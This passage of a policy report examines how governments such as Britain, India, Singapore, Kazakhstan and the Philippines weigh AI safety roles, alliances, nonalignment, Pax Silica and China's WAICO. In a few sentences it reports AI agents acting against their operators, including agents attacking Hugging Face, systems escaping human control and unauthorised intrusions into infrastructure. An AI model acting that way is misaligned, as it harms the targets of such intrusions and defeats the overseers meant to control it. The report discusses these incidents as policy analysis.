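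Evidence from a third country could be more valuable between rivals. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would show that an agent's intrusion into the other country's sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. If an American agent reached a Chinese power company through a rented server in Singapore, Beijing would have little reason to trust the American developer's records, but the server's operator would have its own. Singapore could supply those quickly only if it already required operators to keep such records and had decided who could see them.

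An incident channel would also need technical staff to analyse the evidence, and Triolo suggests that existing AI safety institutions could house them. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main US federal testing agency at $15 million and that of Britain's AISI at nearly $90 million, and they note that China has no equivalent central body. On those figures, Britain is better equipped to examine an incident than the civilian testers in the US or China, but Beijing might not accept a Five Eyes member as neutral. Singapore, which led much of the Network's joint testing, might be easier for Beijing to accept, although it has signed the San Francisco Declaration too.

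## Do partner governments fear the same things?

Partner governments worry about AI for different reasons, and several worry more about losing access to it than about the technology itself. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would "encourage" AI, "not rein it in". Hours later his close ally Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told the assembly that governments must heed industry insiders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to Hughes in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

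### Five fears

Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July. Misuse means the model does what its user wants, but the user is a criminal, a terrorist or a hacker working for a hostile state. A government worried about loss of control will want testers to watch what agents do when nobody has asked them to cause harm, while one worried about misuse will care more about whether a stranger can use prompts to get past a model's safeguards.

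Some governments fear what China's armed forces could do with advanced AI, or that Chinese companies will overtake their own. Export controls address those fears, but testing does little to address them. Other governments fear depending on American companies and on the US government, which can give those companies orders. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Anthropic responded to Washington's June order by suspending the models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls, because the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

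The remaining fear is of being left without AI's benefits. The leaders who signed the Call for Control promised to strengthen oversight without widening the gap between countries in access to those benefits, according to the text published by the President of Finland. The Call discusses systems escaping control and unequal access, but does not mention criminals, terrorists or a rival country. That probably made it easier for Kazakhstan and Germany both to sign it.

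A measure that eases one fear can make another worse. Limits on chip exports may slow a Chinese developer and also leave a Malaysian company waiting for hardware. If South Korea trains its own powerful model, it will depend less on the United States, but there will be one more developer to monitor.

### Threats, abandonment and entrapment

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), a study of Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979, the political scientist Stephen Walt argued that states join forces against the country that threatens them most, which may not be the most powerful one. He judged a country's threat by its total resources, its proximity, its ability to attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. This explains why Western Europe sided with the United States during the Cold War, although the United States was stronger than the Soviet Union. It also helps explain why Japan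 restricts sales to China and not to the United States, which leads in AI. China is close by, and Tokyo distrusts its intentions.

A partner may also change its mind about American intentions. In December 2025 the Danish Defence Intelligence Service wrote that the United States was using its economic power, including threats of high tariffs, to impose its will, and that it no longer ruled out military force, even against allies. By Walt's reasoning, this assessment should make Denmark more interested in other partners, even if Denmark doesn't come to see the United States as an enemy.

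Walt's theory fits loss of control less well because he was writing about threats from states. An AI agent has no territory, and the companies most likely to release a dangerous one are in the United States, which protects many of these partners. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, nonetheless applies the theory to AI. Its Technical Governance Team's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that even enemies cooperate against an urgent common threat, as China's Nationalists and Communists did when they suspended their civil war to fight Japan.

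The team concedes that critics may not find the AI threat clear, external or possible to defeat, and that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. It also considers only coalitions that formed, which leaves out cases where a shared threat failed to produce one. In the summer of 1939, for example, Britain, France and the Soviet Union all had reason to fear Germany, but their talks failed and the Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany.

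Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes two fears that allies have about each other. One is abandonment, in which an ally leaves or fails to help when needed. The other is entrapment, in which a government is drawn into an ally's quarrel over interests it doesn't share. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. For example, a government that supports its ally firmly is less likely to lose it but more likely to get caught up in its disputes.

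Snyder was writing about military alliances. Losing an early look at a model is much less serious than losing a defence guarantee, but the trade-off is similar. For a partner in AI safety, abandonment would mean losing American models or chips, and entrapment would mean suffering Chinese retaliation for a policy made in Washington.

Britain seems more afraid of abandonment. Hughes reports that Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said AISI's special access to American models was part of why the government would want to stay aligned with Washington. Jones still thought Britain could have signed the Call for Control and offered to broker American agreement on how to apply it. Other governments had similar worries about access. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that at their June summit, days after the order to Anthropic, the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme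 that would let other countries use advanced American models.

Washington may have given partners more reason to fear entrapment too. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed a US statement on AI in June. Brookings quotes the draft as saying that Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined both. But the wording could also cover a scheme that Japan, South Korea and Europe set up among themselves. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter.

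### What eight governments put first

Governments rarely rank their fears in public, so the order in this table is inferred from what ministers said, what officials published and what the governments funded in 2025 and 2026.

| Government | Main fear | Another strong worry | Role that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Misuse by hostile states and criminals | Losing early access to American models | Testing models before release |
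| Canada | Dependence on the United States | Loss of control | Testing and setting standards with similar countries |
| Japan | Chinese military strength | Falling behind in AI | Controlling chipmaking equipment, joint testing |
| South Korea | Falling behind and depending on others | Chinese retaliation | Supplying memory chips, joint testing |
| Netherlands | Chinese espionage and military use of Dutch technology | American control over Dutch companies | Licensing lithography machines |
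| India | Being left without AI's benefits | Dependence on foreign technology | Supply-chain work, wider access to AI |
| Singapore | Misuse, especially hacking and fraud | Conflict between the great powers | Leading joint tests |
| United Arab Emirates | Being left without advanced chips | Losing American approval | Hosting data centres under American conditions |

Britain's ranking of threats is the hardest to judge. Burnham took the warnings about humanity's survival seriously, but the threat he described in most detail was Russian. He said that Russian agencies had used bots and fake websites and had forged the branding of 28 British organisations, according to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. Russia rejected the allegations. Burnham announced a centre to detect and disrupt such campaigns and, according to Stan's (2026) *'Rise to this moment'*, an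 AI defence partnership with the United States. His office also told developers that it expected full visibility of new frontier models, and testing the models before release is the obvious way to get it.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, is more worried about who owns the technology. He told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning great powers and giant cloud companies. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, which quotes the speech, puts Canada's programme for domestic computing power at £1.1 billion. Chatham House reported that, after the Call for Control, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, urged like-minded countries to form coalitions to build and govern AI. Canada's October agreement with Britain fits that plan.

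Japan's main fear differs between defence and AI policy. In its 2025 white paper, the defence ministry called China's military activity the greatest strategic challenge Japan had ever faced. The country's 2025 AI law and plan reflect more worry that Japan has fallen behind, and aim to make it the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. Japan therefore has good reason to control chipmaking equipment, but less reason to impose strict rules on developers.

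South Korea wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and it pays groups of domestic companies to compete at building models. Brookings, citing the Korean science ministry, reports that the research group Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. The ministry counts eight Korean models for 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese ones. Such projects don't end a country's dependence on the United States. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, whose supply Washington could interrupt.

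The Dutch fear both China and dependence on the United States. In May 2025 the defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that Chinese spying on the Dutch chip industry was intensifying. Two months earlier, parliament had passed motions urging the government to depend less on American software and cloud companies. The fear of China supports the licensing of ASML's machines, while the fear of dependence helps explain the Dutch objection to the MATCH Act.

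India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that governing AI also meant ensuring access for everyone, especially in the global South, where computing power and talent are scarcest. The AI guidelines his government published that November include "innovation over restraint" among their principles. In the United Arab Emirates, Abu Dhabi's government announced a plan in January 2025 to spend 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) and run itself largely with AI by 2027. India and the Emirates both want more AI, but the Emirates can pay for the chips and have accepted American conditions to get them.

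Singapore's government worries most visibly about cyberattacks. In July 2025 its security minister disclosed that a hacking group was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. He named the group, which Google's security researchers had linked to China, but did not name a country. In January 2026 Singapore published guidance on AI agents that covers unauthorised and mistaken actions. Leading the Network's tests on fraud and data leaks fits these concerns and doesn't require Singapore to accuse China of anything.

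### The Paris refusal and the word "safety"

At the end of the Paris summit in February 2025, about sixty governments signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed it, and so did every government in the table except Britain. The United States also refused.

The two refusals came from different concerns. The US vice president, J. D. Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. Britain therefore wanted more attention to at least one kind of danger, while Vance wanted less regulation. Critics suspected that Britain was following the United States, which the British government denied.

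Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, and not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre's tasks include evaluating adversaries' AI systems and resisting what the department considers burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The Network removed "safety" from its name six months later.

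The new names reflect a change in emphasis and little more. AISI still studies loss of control, including unsanctioned actions by AI agents. It has also worked with Canada on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, though RUSI calls the project small and narrow. The Network's old name also no longer fit two of its leading members, Britain and the United States, which had dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Canada and Japan kept the word, and Australia chose it for the institute it announced in November 2025.

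In the American case, the change shows a real conflict with some partners. Washington wants its testers to look for dangers in Chinese models and to oppose foreign rules on American ones, but the European Commission's AI Office has a legal duty to enforce such rules.

### What surveys can show

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports how much people in 25 countries trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. Pew interviewed about 28,000 adults outside the United States in early 2025 and counted answers of "a lot" or "some" as trust. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China.

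Public trust in the United States seems to have little to do with whether a government signs American texts. At least half of adults in India, Israel and South Korea trusted the United States on AI, compared with fewer than half in Australia, Britain and Japan, though all six governments signed the San Francisco Declaration. At least half also trusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia and South Africa, whose governments did not sign.

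Some survey answers about AI may reflect opinions of Trump. Pew Research Center found that 53 per cent of Australians on the political right trusted the United States to regulate AI, against 15 per cent on the left. Opinions about technical regulation alone would probably not divide Australians so sharply. Only 7 per cent of Japanese adults trusted China to regulate AI, which matches their government's concern, though Pew did not ask about military threats.

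*The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who may influence policy, run by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore. Between 5 January and 20 February 2026, 2,008 researchers, officials, business people and others answered online. The institute chose respondents for their knowledge and positions, so the results don't represent the general public. It also gave each country equal weight, so fewer than 70 people from Timor-Leste count for as much as 246 from Singapore.

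The survey asked, "What are the top three challenges facing Southeast Asia?" Sixty per cent chose climate change and 51.7 per cent chose economic tensions between major powers, the top answer in Singapore. AI wasn't among the eight options, so the results can't show how it compares with them. Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia* gives the wording of another question, which asked which of the two rivals, China or the United States, the region should choose if it were forced to align itself with one. Fifty-two per cent chose China and 48 per cent chose the United States.

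Lin and colleagues found that, despite this narrow lead, only 39.8 per cent of respondents in the region trusted China, while 44 per cent trusted the United States and 65.6 per cent trusted Japan. Fulcrum's *Southeast Asia Not Choosing Sides but Options* points out that, for both China and the United States, more respondents worried about the country's influence than welcomed it.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Pushing Southeast Asia Toward China* (2026) stresses that American leadership has replaced Chinese aggression as the region's biggest geopolitical concern. American leadership was chosen by 51.9 per cent of survey respondents, but 51.4 per cent chose global scam operations and 48.2 per cent chose aggressive behaviour in the South China Sea. These differences are small, and respondents could evidently choose several answers.

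Europeans have also become warier of Washington. In *How Trump is making China great again* (2026), Timothy Garton Ash, Ivan Krastev and Mark Leonard report a November 2025 European Council on Foreign Relations poll of about 26,000 people in 21 countries. Asked what the United States was to their country, only 16 per cent of respondents in EU states chose an ally that shares "our interests and values", and the most common answer was a necessary partner. The question didn't mention AI, but people who see the United States as a necessary partner may still accept shared work if they think their country needs it.

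Governments often act differently from what such polls suggest. Ministers read intelligence that voters never see, and they hear from companies and allies who want something specific. Few people base their vote on AI policy, so a government can ignore a widely held but weak opinion. In the United States, for example, Pew Research Center's *Young adults concerned about AI* (2026) found that in June 2026, 52 per cent of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Three months later, the president told the United Nations he would only encourage AI.

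### Did the incidents of summer 2026 change minds?

The summer of 2026 was a test of whether a shared shock makes governments fear the same thing. The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) attributes AI's prominence at the General Assembly partly to systems escaping human control. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* says reports of such abilities prompted the Call for Control. But Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said he was responding to concerns from AI companies' own representatives. Insiders had been giving such warnings for years, so the incidents may have made leaders more willing to believe them.

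The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025, and neither was among the first signatories of the Call, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. China, India, Japan and South Korea signed the Paris statement but were not among the Call's first signatories. Comparing the two lists isn't entirely fair, because the Call demands more and remains open for signature, but it does show that the incidents didn't quickly produce a wider consensus.

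Canada is a better example of a change. In June 2025 Solomon said that his government would put less weight on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits. Fifteen months later Carney signed a text calling for mandatory testing. The incidents may have persuaded him, but Washington had also cut off Anthropic's models in the meantime, and fear of dependence alone could lead a country to want independent testers. Albanese's office learned of the Medicare breach two days before Australia signed, which was probably too late for the breach to affect the decision.

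Washington's position changed too, although Trump called concerns about AI a hoax. His officials proposed an incident channel to China and asked to see new models before Britain did, mainly to protect American computer systems. Støre wanted an institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Burnham wanted common standards through the G20.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, disagreed with how the leaders described the problem. He told the news agency behind the cash.ch report that governments were losing control of companies, not of a technology. He thought a global treaty would take years, while the European Union and the United States could use existing laws against the companies and their executives. All these people were discussing the same incidents from that summer, but they disagreed about what the incidents meant.

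### Different reasons for the same role

Governments may not need to agree on the threat. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that judges often agree on a ruling without agreeing on the principle behind it. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the gap* (2021), arguing that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term dangers could support many of the same policies.

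Governments already cooperate in this way. The Dutch license ASML's machines partly to protect their own technological lead, while American officials want the licences in order to slow China. Norway joined Pax Silica in May 2026 while also strengthening its ties on critical minerals and technology, according to the Norwegian Government's *Norway joins the Pax Silica initiative* (2026). Four months later it helped launch the Call for Control. Norway could act on both Chinese power and runaway software without deciding which was the greater danger.

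Governments that fear different things run into trouble when they have to define a role precisely. A government worried about loss of control would want developers to report an agent's unauthorised access even if nobody was hurt, because it may be an early sign of worse behaviour. A government worried mainly about criminals using AI might see little point in collecting such reports. Both could promise to share reports of "serious incidents" and discover only after an incident that they meant different things by the term.

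A partner will also keep its role only as long as it has a reason to. The Emirates would have much less reason to accept American security conditions if Chinese chips became good enough to replace American ones. Japan would fear China more in that case, but its export controls on chipmaking equipment would already have partly failed.

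## What does a tradition of nonalignment rule out?

A government may fear AI as much as its neighbours do and still refuse a role to avoid joining a great power's bloc. India, Indonesia, Kenya and many other states have made staying out of blocs a principle of foreign policy. So far, the principle has ruled out less on AI than its history would suggest. Four of the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026 (India, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) are full members of the Non-Aligned Movement.

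### Bandung and Belgrade

In April 1955 representatives of 29 Asian and African governments met in Bandung, Indonesia. Their final communiqué lists ten principles for relations between states. One is respect for every country's right to defend itself, alone or with others, and the next is that countries should not let collective defence serve the particular interests of a big power. These two principles were a compromise, because India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, disliked military pacts, while Pakistan, the Philippines, Thailand and Turkey, which also attended, belonged to pacts with the United States.

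The Belgrade conference of September 1961, which founded the Non-Aligned Movement, was stricter. A preparatory meeting in Cairo had decided that participants should follow an independent policy and stay out of military alliances that arose from great-power conflicts. They could still have a defence agreement with a great power, or let it use a base, if the arrangement was unrelated to those conflicts. The 25 participating governments declared that they "do not wish to form a new bloc and cannot be a bloc".

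Nonaligned countries did want a role in arms control. The Belgrade declaration called for people from nonaligned countries to serve on the teams that would inspect disarmament. In 1962 eight countries outside NATO and the Warsaw Pact, including India, Brazil and Ethiopia, proposed an international commission of scientists to examine data on suspected nuclear tests. The superpowers never set it up, but the commission would have had a defined technical role in an arms race between other countries, which is roughly the role a nonaligned tester of AI models would have today.

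Nonalignment differs from neutrality, which is a legal status in war. A neutral country may not, for example, let either side march troops across its territory, whereas a nonaligned country can take sides in a dispute and even fight. Hedging means keeping useful ties with rival powers to avoid depending on either, and a government can do it without declaring any principle. Strategic autonomy is the ability to decide without another power's permission, which France claims while belonging to NATO. Multi-alignment means working closely with several powers on different matters. India, for instance, works with the United States, Japan and Australia in the Quad, and with China and Russia, among others, in BRICS.

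Governments have long interpreted nonalignment loosely. India asked the United States for military help during its 1962 border war with China, and in 1971 it signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in which the two countries agreed to consult if either was attacked. Nonalignment's founding texts also concern military pacts, so governments can reasonably disagree about whether a declaration on chip supply chains resembles one.

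### What the tradition predicts

A state that follows a tradition of nonalignment can be expected to refuse an AI role that names an adversary, puts its officials under another government's direction, or forbids it to work with anyone else. It should be more willing to take a role that is technical, open to every government, or under the United Nations. The prediction would be weakened if such a state joined an arrangement that one great power had set up against another, or stayed out of one that was open to all.

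Self-interest could also explain many of the cases that fit this prediction. South Africa signed the Call for Control, which is open to all and proposes work through the UN, but it gave up nothing by signing. Better tests are cases where a nonaligned government could gain chips, investment or protection by joining something that looks like a bloc.

### India, the Emirates and Singapore

India does not belong to the Network, but this is weak evidence that it refused to join. It announced its own AI safety institute only in January 2025, two months after the Network began, and there is no public sign that it turned down an invitation.

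In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the first held in a developing country. Governments from rival blocs had attended the earlier summits, so the series suited a nonaligned host. On the sidelines of the New Delhi summit, India signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

The government's stated reasons were mostly industrial. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* reports that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and information technology minister, said at the time that Indian engineers were already designing two-nanometre chips and that the semiconductor industry would need about a million more skilled workers. The newspaper also connects the November declaration to China's control over minerals. China does about 90 per cent of the world's processing and separation of rare earths and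 makes 94 per cent of its permanent magnets.

Indian critics at first complained that the country was left out. In December 2025, Swain argued in *Why India has no place in the 'Pax Silica' order* that Washington doubted India's reliability more than its technical ability, and wanted partners who would accept American leadership "without constant hedging". After India joined, critics complained that it had given up too much. Bharat Bhushan warned in *Insurance At The Cost Of Strategic Autonomy*, published in the Deccan Chronicle, that coalition rules could override India's own plans for its chip industry. He said Canada, the Netherlands and others had kept more freedom by taking part without signing.

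Bhushan's claim that the signatories agreed to follow American standards and oversight goes well beyond what the non-binding declaration requires. His worry about relying on American technology is stronger, since that reliance could limit India's choices whatever the declaration says. But supporters of signing also appealed to autonomy. In *With Pax Silica, India gets a seat at the table* (The Indian Express, 2026), Bhagat and Kumar argued that a country unable to secure its own technology hands its strategic autonomy to others. They wanted India to join several overlapping coalitions. If both sides can appeal to autonomy, the principle alone can't have settled whether India should sign.

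The United Arab Emirates has responded differently to similar American conditions. In December 2021 it suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighter jets, and an Emirati official cited restrictions on how the country could use them. American officials had also worried about Huawei equipment in Emirati telephone networks. A few years later, the Emirates accepted security conditions and reporting requirements in return for AI chips. It has kept its ties with China. It belongs to BRICS, and its air force trained with China's in Xinjiang in 2023 and 2024. The Emirates could buy fighter jets from France, but nobody else sold AI chips as good as Nvidia's. That probably explains the different responses better than any change of principle does.

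Singapore's choices are easier to reconcile with the tradition. It leads technical tests in the Network, and the Call for Control is open to all. The San Francisco Declaration fits less well, because Washington organised it as part of its rivalry with Beijing. But the Declaration does not name China, and signing it did not oblige Singapore to enforce American export controls.

### China's offer

China's rival to these arrangements is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Beijing proposed it in July 2025, when an official said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Twenty-nine governments signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

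Members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) agree to promote cooperation and "global governance" of AI, and to keep its development beneficial, safe and fair, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). The agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but WAICO is an independent organisation based in Shanghai. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. The published summaries mention no duty to test a particular model, restrict an export or report an incident, so by this reference's definition WAICO has so far given its members no roles.

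Joining the World AI Cooperation Organization involves more legal formality than joining Pax Silica, because governments have to ratify or accept the agreement. China was the first to ratify, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, by which time the agreement had 38 signatories, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. Vietnam, Brunei, Iran and Tanzania were among the countries that signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

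The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization included ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The full list comes from *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* on Supercar Blondie, a car and technology website, but it matches Reuters' regional totals. Twenty-two of the 29 are full members of the Non-Aligned Movement, and the other seven, including China and Russia, are observers.

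| Government | Non-Aligned Movement | Network | Call for Control | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | member | – | – | yes | – |
| Singapore | member | yes | yes | yes | – |
| United Arab Emirates | member | – | yes | yes | – |
| Philippines | member | – | – | yes | – |
| Kazakhstan | observer | – | yes | yes | founder |
| Kenya | member | yes | yes | – | founder |
| South Africa | member | – | yes | – | founder |
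| Indonesia | member | – | – | – | founder |
| Malaysia | member | – | – | – | founder |
| Brazil | observer | – | – | – | founder |

Beijing presents WAICO as the opposite of a bloc. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* reports that President Xi Jinping said it answered the call of the global South. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that he also opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, and that he offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars. Science and Technology Daily attacked the San Francisco Declaration, arguing that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and cause the signatories' own companies to lose markets.

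Some of this criticism is fair. Pax Silica's founders chose whom to admit, and India was not invited at first. But China proposed WAICO, hosts it and keeps the official copy of its founding agreement, and no G7 country has joined. Reuters reported in August, in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post, that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some leading Chinese models. Under such limits, a country that had chosen WAICO for its openness could lose access to Chinese models, much as foreigners briefly lost access to Anthropic's.

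India signed the American-led declaration but did not join the organisation that is supposed to be open to all, either as a founder or with the eight governments that signed at the end of July. This is the reverse of what one would expect from a tradition of nonalignment. India has a disputed border with China, where twenty Indian soldiers died in a clash in 2020. Its fear of China and its wish for a chip industry explain its choices better than nonalignment does.

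Kenya fits the prediction much better. It is the only government in both the Network and WAICO. Kenya and Singapore are the Network's only full members of the Non-Aligned Movement, and the other members are the European Union, the United States and US treaty allies. Kenya still took part in the joint tests, so the other members' alliances don't seem to deter a nonaligned government from technical work. But Kenya isn't equally distant from the two powers. The United States named it a major non-NATO ally in 2024, a status that makes military cooperation easier but carries no promise of defence.

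Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil seem to come closest to refusing, though there is no public record of any of them declining a particular role. All three founded WAICO, and none was among the first signatories of the Call for Control or has joined the Network or Pax Silica. Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs signed for it in Shanghai, and Brazil sent its minister for public-sector management and innovation, which suggests that they were interested in what AI could do for their economies and public services. Malaysia remains outside the American coalition, but its permit rule helps to enforce American chip controls. It can describe that rule as its own law, which would be harder with a duty from Washington.

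### Kazakhstan and the demand to choose

Kazakhstan calls its policy "multi-vector", meaning that it seeks practical relations with competing powers. Its minister Zhaslan Madiyev signed Pax Silica's declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Three weeks later, he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

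Madiyev said that countries were competing for talent, computing power, data and a chance to shape international rules. Kazakhstan offered to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office, according to The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026). The newspaper also names Qatar as a WAICO founder. This is probably a mistake, because Qatar was already in Pax Silica and Reuters reported a month later that Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups.

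The State Department's draft letter would have ended this arrangement. It warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and urged governments to "choose deliberately". An American official told Reuters that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision. This concern has some merit, because a government that shares plans for protecting chips with Washington and works on technical standards in Shanghai might pass on information unintentionally.

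Central Asian governments did not rush to choose. Four days after the Reuters report, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to jointly build an AI platform for research, according to bne IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). Kazakh officials said nothing in public about the draft. Uzbekistan, a WAICO founder, was more open. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, said that American companies offered the most advanced chips and models and China offered much cheaper open-source models, and "we would like to have access to both".

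Kazakhstan has some bargaining power because it mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors that year. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) points out that WAICO matters more for projects involving data or advanced technology than for mining. Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, had made a similar distinction in January, saying that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity". A compromise along these lines would let Kazakhstan sell minerals to the American coalition but exclude it from the most sensitive work.

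A demand for exclusivity comes closer to a role that nonalignment would rule out than anything in the published texts. None of the declarations contains such a demand, and the letter was only a draft. India, Singapore and the Emirates would lose nothing by promising to stay out of WAICO, so the demand would mainly affect Kazakhstan, and countries such as Indonesia or Kenya if Washington later wanted them in Pax Silica.

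### The Philippine hub

The Philippines has had a mutual defence treaty with the United States since 1951. It joined Pax Silica in April 2026 and agreed to host the coalition's first big industrial site, a manufacturing hub of about 1,620 hectares (4,000 acres) at New Clark City, north of Manila. The government says the project could create 100,000 to 130,000 jobs, according to CBS News' *Protests against planned AI hub in Philippines flare ahead of Trump's visit*. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. sees a chance for the country to move from assembling electronics into advanced manufacturing.

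The land is near a former American air base. Philippine senators voted in 1991 against letting American forces stay, and the Philippines joined the Non-Aligned Movement two years later. Some of the Indigenous Aeta people living in the area have already resisted one round of building. Petronila Capiz-Muñoz, an Aeta leader, said her community put up barricades against the bulldozers after receiving an order in 2019 to leave within seven days. She said the state agency that manages the land had now given them until December, and that they learned about the hub from social media, according to Daily Tribune's *Groups, Aeta community launch anti-Pax Silica network* (2026).

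At least 70 organisations had joined the opposition network by its launch in August, and one petition had nearly 400,000 signatures, according to Gulf News' *Is AI dissent starting to spook investors in the Philippines?*. On 10 September protesters clashed with police outside an investors' forum in Manila. Grist's *America's AI ambitions threaten Indigenous lands in the Philippines* reports that activists counted at least 27 injured protesters, while police said 16 of their own people had minor injuries. The agency estimated that the hub would need about 3 gigawatts of power. If it ran constantly, it would use 26.3 terawatt-hours a year, nearly as much as the country's service sector used in 2024.

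The protesters object to American control as well as to the project's demands on land, water and electricity, which would cause trouble for any project of this size, whoever sponsored it. Giovanni Tapang, one of the network's organisers, said the pact chained domestic resources to American policies. Student groups feared that it would draw the country further into the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, according to Daily Tribune's *Marcos stands firm on Pax Silica amid protests over Tarlac AI hub* (2026). Angelo Kairos dela Cruz, who runs a climate policy institute, wanted the Philippines to aspire to neutrality even while it negotiated, and complained that nobody had said who would own the land, the data or the chips, according to Philstar's *Pax Silica debate a 'straw man'?* (2026). In Chinese state media, Global Times' *Pax Silica only makes the Philippines a sacrificial pawn* presented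 the protests as proof that Manila was giving up its sovereignty.

Marcos replied on 20 November that there were no provisions to protest against because there was "no deal yet", and that the site would have no data centres. He also made his own sovereignty argument, that Southeast Asian countries should help decide where AI goes and not only buy it. The two governments had planned to sign a final agreement in November but then aimed for the end of the year. The protests may not have caused the delay, but a Philippine trade official said investors had begun asking whether the project would go ahead.

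The Philippines, a treaty ally, has had far more public resistance than India, where the main objections to Pax Silica came from commentators. This is probably because the Philippines offered land, while India signed a text. Safety roles can also bring foreigners onto a country's territory, for example to check where chips have gone or to investigate a breached server. Japan, another ally, was slow to let American specialists into its defence networks even when Chinese hackers were inside them.

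### Form, wording and harder requests

Nonalignment has mostly affected the form these roles take. India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates accepted an American-led text that named no adversary, set up no common authority and left their laws unchanged. India has been selective about such American projects before. In 2022 it joined three of the four parts of the US-led Indo-Pacific Economic Framework but stayed out of the trade part because it was unsure what commitments would follow.

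The record of signed declarations may make nonalignment look like a weaker constraint than it is, because diplomats draft declarations to suit the governments they want to sign them. Nobody has yet asked India to sign an AI text that names China, and its signature on a vaguer text doesn't show that it would sign one that did. The softer wording is also worse for safety because it gives a nonaligned state no specific task.

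The San Francisco working groups could provide a better test. If one of them asked India to refuse a sale to a listed Chinese company, or asked Singapore to give American officials access to a data centre's customer records, that government would have to decide whether it objected to the wording or to the task itself.

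## How does economic coercion change the decision?

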